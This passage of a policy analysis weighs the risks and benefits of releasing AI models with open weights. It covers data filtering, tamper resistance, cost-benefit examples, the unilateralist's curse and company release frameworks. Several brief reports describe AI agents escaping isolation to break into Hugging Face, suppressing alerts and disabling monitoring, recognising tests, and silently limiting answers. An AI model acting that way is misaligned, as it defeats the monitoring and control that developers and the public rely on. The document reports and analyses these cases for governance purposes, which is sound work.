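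In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The resulting models did much worse on the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after the main training can withstand.

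O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms. The further training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. They think suitable training material would be harder to get, because the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to build. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The model may add little in that case, since the person could have read the same material. But no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

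Filters that remove dangerous material from training data can also remove much that is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the harmful material, but only 44% of what it removed was harmful. A model that never sees the other 56% may be worse at ordinary biology. The paper proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training and then deleting those parameters, an approach that is less affected by wrongly labelled documents.

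Other researchers have tried to make filtering harder to undo:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed single tokens instead of whole documents. With models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Removing whole documents raised the amount only 1.5 times.
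- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge while it was learning everything else. With models of one billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

Filtering may also be weaker than it looks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model without dangerous information won't necessarily be slow to learn it. When they tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, a change that took little effort and left the filtered model's behaviour the same removed most of its advantage over the unfiltered one. This shows that a model can look resistant because of how the testers attacked it, but the experiment was short and they ran it only three times, so it doesn't show that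 filtering is useless. The results in *DETER* may also depend on the choice of attack, since they too measure how much further training an attacker needs.

All these models are small, and the larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The method also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to find flaws in programs. Filtering is cheap enough to be worth doing for any open-weight model, but it doesn't yet justify publishing one that would otherwise be too dangerous.

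### What people gain from open weights

Much of the evidence above exists only because researchers had the weights. Hossain and colleagues couldn't have altered 21 models through a company's website. Researchers with their own copy can examine how a model works inside, and others can repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Researchers with the weights also don't need permission from a company that might dislike the result. METR, by contrast, had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review.

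Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else, and a law firm can do the same with its clients' secrets. This privacy conflicts with the monitoring that developers rely on to catch fraudsters, because developers can't see requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones, as The Decoder reports of two recent models, and users can adapt them to their needs. A small company can build a product on one without worrying that its supplier will raise the price, withdraw the model or start selling a rival product. Open-weight models also put pressure on closed developers' prices. The value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI itself and relied on related evidence, such as an estimate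 that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to countries' national income in the long run. Open-source software is a reasonable comparison because people can freely copy and improve it, but AI models cost far more to make and run, so the figure could be badly wrong for them.

An important benefit for governments is independence from American companies. Mistral, a French developer, presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain control over its own technology. The suspension of Fable 5 gave other countries a practical reason to want this, since one letter from Washington cut off their hospitals' and businesses' access to it. A country that already has an open-weight model on its own servers can depend on it because nobody can recall the weights, though this is also what makes open weights dangerous.

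Open weights also help defenders who don't qualify for restricted programmes. An independent researcher can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red, and a volunteer in a country without an approved partner may have no other way to search code for flaws with a capable model. Attackers can use the same open model, but they would often have got a capable model anyway by breaking rules that the volunteer would follow.

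### How far open models lag behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines many tests. The lag averaged eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking ability matters more for many of the decisions described so far. In July AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests,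 so this figure doesn't mean the gap widened again after July.

By these figures, a company that withholds a closed model can only delay the spread of its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If AISI's range still holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027, which fits British officials' expectation that this could happen in 2027. Criminals could then use that model instead of Astra, and restrictions on Astra would mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

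The lag between open-weight and closed models isn't fixed. Epoch AI and AISI compare open-weight models with closed models that are already on the market, and distillation may have helped some open-weight developers catch up. Outsiders can't distil a model that a company withholds altogether, so rivals might take longer to match it. The average lag is also a poor guide to the lag in any one ability. Open-weight models could catch up sooner in writing code than in planning a long attack.

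### A Chinese model tested by two governments

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, the British UK AISI and the American CAISI, jointly tested its hacking ability before that date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the most recent leading models. But it did better than GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with exploits and attacks.

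Kimi K3's missing safeguards matter mainly while people use the model through Moonshot's own service. Once the weights are public, the risk depends on how capable the model is. Kimi K3 added little to what the best closed models could already do, but it gave people who use open-weight models a better hacking tool than they had before.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and then tested what would happen if somebody removed the refusals, whereas Moonshot was preparing to publish a model that didn't refuse offensive hacking requests in the first place. The 11 days between the two planned steps were the last chance to act on a bad result, but neither institute had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing.

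### Tiers of openness

The tiered scheme that Özcan and colleagues propose has four levels of access:

| Access | When it is appropriate | What the developer has to show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Most models | Assess the risks by the best current standards and show that they are low enough |
| Approved researchers can download the weights | Advanced models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value | Check the researchers' credentials and their security against leaks |
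| Researchers use the model in a closed environment without getting the weights | Models that are useful to study but too risky to hand over | Keep the weights secure and maintain the environment |
| No release | Models that the developer can't release safely | Nothing further, unless it wants to move the model to a more open level |

The evidence should come from tests against specific threats, such as helping a beginner make a known virus. Özcan and colleagues want government institutes to set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity, and suggest presenting the evidence in a safety case. They don't specify the thresholds, so two careful developers could still put the same model on different levels.

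Approved downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Özcan and colleagues compare them with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which are open only to trusted researchers. A leak from such a database is serious, but it exposes information about a fixed group of people, whereas a leaked model gives everyone a tool they can keep using. As with partner accounts, the chance of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of research groups, and one leak is enough to turn a restricted release into an open one. A closed environment avoids this but rules out some of the experiments that make open weights valuable.

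A greater difficulty is that nobody can enforce the scheme on every developer. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests. No common standard required DeepSeek to find out whether the update was as dangerous as Claude Opus 4, and general scores don't show that it was. Licences can't replace enforcement. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military purposes.

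The scheme can help even if only some developers follow it. A developer whose model is weaker than existing open-weight ones adds little danger by publishing it, so the decisions of the few companies with the strongest models matter most. If those companies agreed on a threshold, they could slow the spread of dangerous abilities considerably. But a company that refused to join would gain users from the others' restraint, so each has a reason to leave.

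Because some developers will probably publish dangerous models whatever others do, Petropoulos and colleagues also recommend protections that work no matter which model an attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more rigorously, and power companies could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks.

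## Weighing release against restriction

If somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model, a developer that holds its own model back gains only time. Meanwhile, honest users go without the model. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) that policymakers should ask whether a tool's total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers, rather than whether it could help an attacker, since most security tools could.

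For each option, a developer has to estimate how much harm it would add and how much benefit people would lose. The developer also has to consider whether it could reverse the decision, when rivals will offer a similar model, and how wrong each estimate might be.

Being able to undo a release can change whether a developer should release now or wait, even when the odds of harm stay the same. In an invented example, a release has a 90% chance of a $20 million net benefit and a 10% chance of a $150 million net loss, for an average gain of $3 million. If another month of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay costs $2 million, waiting is worth $16 million on average. But if the developer could switch the model off after losing only $10 million, releasing immediately would be worth $17 million on average, slightly more than waiting. A developer with a well-monitored hosted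 service may be able to limit the loss this way, but publishing the weights risks the full $150 million.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. While only partners have the model, they fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month. A rival will release an equally capable model to the public in four months. Each flaw still open when attackers get such a model costs $50,000 in expected harm.

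If the developer releases the model now, the expected harm is $50 million. If it waits four months, about 240 flaws are left:

*flaws left = 1,000 × (1 − 0.30)^4 ≈ 240*

*harm avoided = (1,000 − 240) × $50,000 ≈ $38 million*

Waiting is worthwhile if the public forgoes less than about $9.5 million in benefits a month ($38 million spread over four months). If partners fix only 5% a month, about 815 flaws remain, and the threshold falls to about $2.3 million a month.

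| Month of waiting | Harm avoided if partners fix 30% a month | Harm avoided if partners fix 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $10.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 3 | $7.4 million | $2.3 million |
| 4 | $5.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $38.0 million | $9.3 million |

At the faster rate, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the early months, so the developer should weigh each month of delay separately. If the public would gain $9 million a month from the model, waiting all four months is $2 million better than releasing at once, while waiting only two months is $7.5 million better.

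To see which assumption decides the matter, suppose the public would gain $4 million a month, and change one assumption at a time:

| Change | Waiting pays if the monthly benefit forgone is below | Decision at $4 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.5 million | Wait |
| The rival arrives in two months | $12.8 million | Wait |
| Attackers have a 25% chance of getting the model at the start | $7.1 million | Wait |
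| Each open flaw costs $25,000 | $4.8 million | Wait |
| Partners fix 5% a month | $2.3 million | Release |

The decision reverses if the repair rate crosses about 9% a month. It would also reverse if the estimated cost per flaw were wrong by enough, and nobody can be sure that the true figure is $50,000 rather than $5,000. But the developer can measure the repair rate within a month or two by counting repairs, and can raise it by paying for more of them.

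There is little public evidence on real repair rates. OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that checks code and proposes fixes, had contributed to over 3,000 repairs of serious flaws about six months after its first private tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). A repair rate can't be calculated from that figure without the number of flaws still open.

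The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of people to deal with AI-reported issues, rather than false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 AI-reported issues they assessed. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl announced a month's break from reviewing such reports.

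The risk of an early leak is also real. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier, according to The Week's *AI arms race*.

### Where the sum fails

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the example. Suppose waiting would also prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. That adds $100 million to the value of waiting, over twice what the repairs save. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds only $1 million. No existing test can distinguish between these probabilities, so the result would depend on which one the developer chose. For harms of this size, it makes more sense to set a capability threshold in advance and refuse to cross it without strong safeguards.

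Other harms, such as a death or a stolen election, have no sensible price. A developer can put a dollar figure on them, but the decision then depends on a figure that few people would accept. Adding everything up also hides who gains and who is harmed. For example, a software company may gain the $4 million while the harm falls on patients at a hospital with an unrepaired system. The developer should report such harms separately, for example as the number of hospitals it expects attackers to shut down.

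The calculation also fails for misalignment, because partners repair software without changing the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in got past controls meant to isolate them, though nobody had told them to attack that company. Four months of repairs would give such agents fewer ways in, but wouldn't make them less likely to try. The developer would have to fix that through training and containment, and a rival's launch date doesn't indicate how long that will take.

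### The period of advantage for defenders

The four months in the example correspond to what OpenAI calls the "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that this is why the company gives only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities.

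According to *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that models specialised for attacks were only months away. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI hosts.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many people should have the tools during this time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few partners to give defenders a head start. In April, OpenAI opened its own programme to vetted government offices at every level, including local ones (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Scott, who advises a software reseller's customers on security, warned in *Why Anthropic's closed approach may be safer than OpenAI's* that wider access could spread powerful abilities too quickly.

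The worked example can help decide how many partners to admit. Suppose new partners would raise the repair rate from 30% to 40% a month, but also raise the chance that attackers get the model at the start from 10% to 25%. The expected saving falls from $34.2 million to $32.6 million, so the developer shouldn't admit them. If that chance rises only to 15%, the expected saving grows to $37.0 million, and the developer should admit them.

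The Week reports that experts disagree on whether AI has favoured either attackers or defenders. Baloo expects defenders to gain more in the long run but thinks attackers have the momentum now.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the example so far, the rival releases its model on a fixed date. In reality, each rival decides for itself whether and when to release, and one mistaken release may be enough to expose everyone to harm.

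*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any of several people could take the same step alone. For example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

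Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models that none of them should release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

*1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 ≈ 67%*

The most optimistic of the five developers decides for everybody, even if none of them is greedy or unusually careless. The more developers there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be.

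Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer should judge its estimate of the net benefit of release as if every other developer had already decided against release. In one of their examples, a developer acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With four developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is larger than the typical error. Developers could also share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain genetic experiments until they agreed on safety rules the next year.

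The 67% figure depends heavily on the five developers judging independently. Developers use similar tests, read the same incident reports and hire each other's researchers. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that real decision-makers are likely to share information. If the five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would be 20%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 44%. A shared error is worse, though, because all five release their models and no developer is left to object.

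The 67% figure could also be too low, because it assumes that every developer is trying to serve the common good. A company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to release a model. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 30%, the chance of at least one wrong release would be 83%.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five bodies must all approve a safe release, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it.

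A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted against the consensus have done far more good than harm. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that their principle would have improved history overall. Some commenters reply that recent technologies can cause irreversible worldwide damage.

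*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising drug can safely pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch dangerous side effects. Extra caution is necessary for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would involve all three. Hosted models now have some later checks, since a developer or a government can switch them off, as happened with Fable 5. Open weights have no such checks, so the curse applies most strongly to them.

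### The case for wider release

**Defenders need the tools.** Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He also expects attackers to avoid closed models because providers can monitor and ban them. Baloo adds that restrictions hurt small organisations most and that American export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders.

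The best reply is that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is found, while a defender benefits only after somebody has fixed it. Some criminals use closed models despite the monitoring, as the dating-app studio did with Claude. Saxe wrote on 1 July that AI had caused no sudden jump in attacks. The Hugging Face break-in followed within two weeks, although its agents came from an internal test, not from criminals.

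**Outsiders find faults that the developer misses or hides.** Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites open-source software and rewards for reporting flaws as proof that openness can improve security. It also reports that Anthropic apologised in June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. Hidden limits like these are easier to notice when many people use a model. A developer can get some of this scrutiny without a public release by giving independent testers access and the right to publish their findings. But the developer still chooses the testers, and a few dozen people won't try everything that millions of customers would.

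**A few companies shouldn't decide who gets access.** Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that the company shouldn't be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". OpenAI also objected to deciding "centrally" who may defend themselves, according to AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. The 2013 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper also raises the worry that teaching powerful groups to act together can make them more powerful.

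A wider hosted release would still leave the same company in control of the accounts. Releasing the weights openly would spread power much further, but attackers would gain some of it too. Publishing the selection criteria and allowing appeals to an outside body would address part of the complaint about concentrated power, with less risk.

**Rivals will release anyway.** Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these abilities would require the United States and China to cooperate in a way they have failed to on other issues. He wants American companies to publish stronger open models too, because otherwise much of the democratic world may run its servers on models under Chinese influence. He admits this would help attackers but considers the dependence a far greater risk. American companies could reduce that dependence by publishing models about as capable as the best Chinese ones, which would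 add much less danger than publishing their strongest.

Waiting can also be worthwhile even if a rival releases its model. In the worked example, the rival is certain to do so, and four months of repairs still save $38 million. Amodei hopes that restraint can spread too, with job applicants and customers rewarding careful companies and competitors then copying them. Being the leading company helps Anthropic set an example, but he accepts that it also speeds up the field. OpenAI announced its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview, but its access programme dated from February, so the timing is weak evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

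### The case for restriction

**Both releasing a model and withholding it can cause irreversible harm.** Florian Tramèr, a professor of computer security at ETH Zurich, warns in The Week that a lone hacker can now try thousands of variants of an attack. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't undo an attack that a released model made possible. However, if a hospital loses its records through a flaw that the withheld model would have found, releasing the model later won't help its patients. Homeland Security News Wire similarly warns that restrictions may waste the defenders' opportunity.

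**Repairs are slow.** Anthropic has called repair the bottleneck, and OpenAI notes that many critical open-source projects depend on small teams with little time or money. In the worked example, slow repairs weaken the case for restricting a model for longer, because each month of waiting achieves less when partners fix fewer flaws. People often treat slow repairs as a reason for longer restriction, but they are a good reason only if the developer also speeds up the repairs.

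**The evidence of safety is weak.** Brockman admits that the Hugging Face incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, even though it had unusually good access to them. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the opposing view of security experts, who think established methods can test and largely control the risks. They may be right about ordinary attacks on well-run systems, but many organisations don't follow those methods, and a developer can't assume they will start before the launch. Still, a developer that waits for proof of safety will never release anything, so the demand for better evidence needs a limit.

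### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the case for restriction is partly advertising. Serazio (2026) points out in *AI “might kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warning people a product might kill everyone also advertises its power to buyers. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes the charge most sharply in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he calls the pattern "scare, hype, release". Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous for the public, the company's valuation rose, and two months later it sold a version with added safeguards. Marcus notes that several people now at Anthropic, including Amodei, had taken part in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

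The companies may also gain politically. *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, cites the analyst Harrison Rolfes, who thinks calls for caution could attract investors before a share offering and give large companies an edge over smaller ones. Conrad Stosz, a former leader of CAISI, says in the same report that the companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves.

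Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings about AI risk make terrible marketing, because they lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. This argument is persuasive for employees' warnings of extinction, but less so for a limited launch like that of Mythos Preview, which brought Anthropic publicity and famous customers.

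A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Two more useful tests are whether outsiders have confirmed the danger and whether the company gave anything up. The warning about Mythos Preview does fairly well on both. AISI confirmed much of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic went without public sales of it for two months. Marcus himself credited the company with "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. But he argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work. Claims by unnamed employees about unreleased models do badly on both tests.

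### Which arguments also apply to misalignment

Most of these arguments assume that the danger comes from a malicious user. Some become weaker, or disappear, when the model itself does things that nobody authorised:

| Argument | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need the tools | Yes | Partly: repaired systems also resist a rogue agent, but a defender's own agent may be the one that misbehaves |
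| Outsiders find faults | Yes | Yes: unexpected behaviour may appear only in varied, real use |
| A few companies shouldn't decide | Yes | Hardly: wider access doesn't give users control over a model that ignores them |
| Rivals will release anyway | Yes, if their models are as capable | Only if their models have the same fault |
| Some harm is irreversible | Yes | Yes, including inside the company |
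| Repairs are slow | Yes | Hardly: the main fault is in the model |
| The evidence of safety is weak | Yes | Yes, and more so, because models can recognise tests |

The argument that rivals will soon release similar models is weaker for safety flaws than for dangerous capabilities. If a competitor's model will soon be just as good at hacking, withholding this one prevents few attacks. But if this model sometimes deletes customers' files without permission and the competitor's doesn't, releasing it leaves each customer who chooses it worse off, however many other models are on sale.

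## Company commitments and laws that bear on the decision

Even when a developer's own estimates favour release, a policy or law may forbid it or change its terms. Some of these rules are promises a company has made and can rewrite. Others let a government or court intervene, mostly after people are already using the model.

| Instrument | Who can stop or change a release | On what ground | At what stage | Penalty |
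|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group | Safeguards don't reduce the risk of severe harm enough | Before release, and during development for Critical models | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic's leadership | Its own judgement of the risk and of its lead over rivals | Development and release | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google's executives, as far as outsiders can tell | The model is dangerous and lacks adequate safeguards | Development and release | None |
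| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | National security | Any time, even after release | No foreign users without a licence |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody directly, but the state can sue | The company broke its own published framework | Before and after release | Up to $1 million per violation |
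| California's business and nuisance laws | A judge | Unfair or deceptive conduct, or danger to the public | Any, including internal tests | Court orders, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Failure to assess or reduce large-scale risks | Once the model affects the EU market | Up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, or loss of the EU market |
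| China's rules on generative AI | The internet regulator | Failed security assessment | Before a public launch | No launch, or suspension of the service |

### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releases. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the group's advice.

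The executives who can overrule the group are also responsible for the company's revenue. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends removing that power. With a binding veto, the group would sometimes block a safe model, but OpenAI could still release it after more tests. For a model rated Critical, a veto therefore seems less risky than letting executives overrule the group.

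Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI has to halt development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it hadn't written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It hadn't done so when it announced that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, in August 2026, it still planned to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* points out that much of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI halted some of its work with Astra, but it had to determine for itself which safeguards would let that work resume.

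The most concrete new rule covers training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of serious misbehaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

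If everything works, a rogue agent should run for about an hour after the monitors detect it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Stopping an agent that quickly requires working monitors, but in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

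In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring but not release. It was still working on a framework to formalize them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also covers release. It requires a safety review before a model moves from closed research environments to practical work by staff, and another before customers get it. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't promise that it will.

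The Anthropic policy in force until February 2026 left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends that Google appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The grades are the opinions of reviewers who mostly take extreme risks seriously, and they cover evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The specific findings are more useful than the grades because readers can check some of them, such as the finding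 that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group, which can be confirmed in the company's framework.

### When rivals do not follow

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if:

1. it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
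2. it publicly acknowledges the change, and
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 61%, allowing 39 times as many harmful requests through. The first condition should prevent this, unless OpenAI concludes that criminals would otherwise have used the rival's model. The clause's effect therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own estimate of marginal risk, which no outsider has to approve.

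Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with commitments to outside audits.

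Like other arguments based on what rivals will do, this one is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for misalignment. In April and November, Anthropic still held models back, though no pledge required it to. This is good evidence about its current leaders, but a later chief executive could release similar models without breaking the policy.

In December 2025, METR compared twelve company policies and found that nine included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. By the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, join under terms everyone can verify.

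Even a written condition may not be binding. METR counted xAI's policy among the nine with conditions for halting a release, but the institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. A developer that wants others to trust its policy should name the person who has to stop the launch, the result that triggers the stop, and the evidence needed to lift it.

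### The White House Accord and the evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may deter companies, since the government had already forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

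In November, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four evaluators. They can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers have, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines selected models, some of them unreleased, to learn whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice. It also sees records of flagged behaviour and of how OpenAI intervened.
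- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire analyses models while they are still in training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

This is far more access than an outside tester gets through a company's website. It should help evaluators find problems that can be hard to see in a finished product, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. ITPro's account describes plans for public reports but mentions no power to veto a release, so the evaluators' influence will depend on what they can publish and when. OpenAI might delay a launch if a damning report came out first, but a report published after the launch could only embarrass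 the company.

A company can limit such reports, as Anthropic did under its arrangement when it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Both companies could make the evaluations more useful by agreeing not to release a model until the evaluators have reported on it, and by letting the evaluators say publicly when a redaction affects their conclusions.

### Requests and orders from Washington

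The federal government has also influenced releases directly. It used export controls, which had the force of law, on Fable 5, but reportedly relied on a request for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to a report by The Information, relayed by The Verge and quoted in the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would begin with a limited preview for a small group of business customers at the government's request. The administration would approve those customers case by case.

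A request is easy to make, and a company is formally free to refuse it. OpenAI had good reason to agree, though, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A request also needn't include a legal ground, a standard for approving customers or an end date, and a rejected hospital would have no obvious way to appeal.

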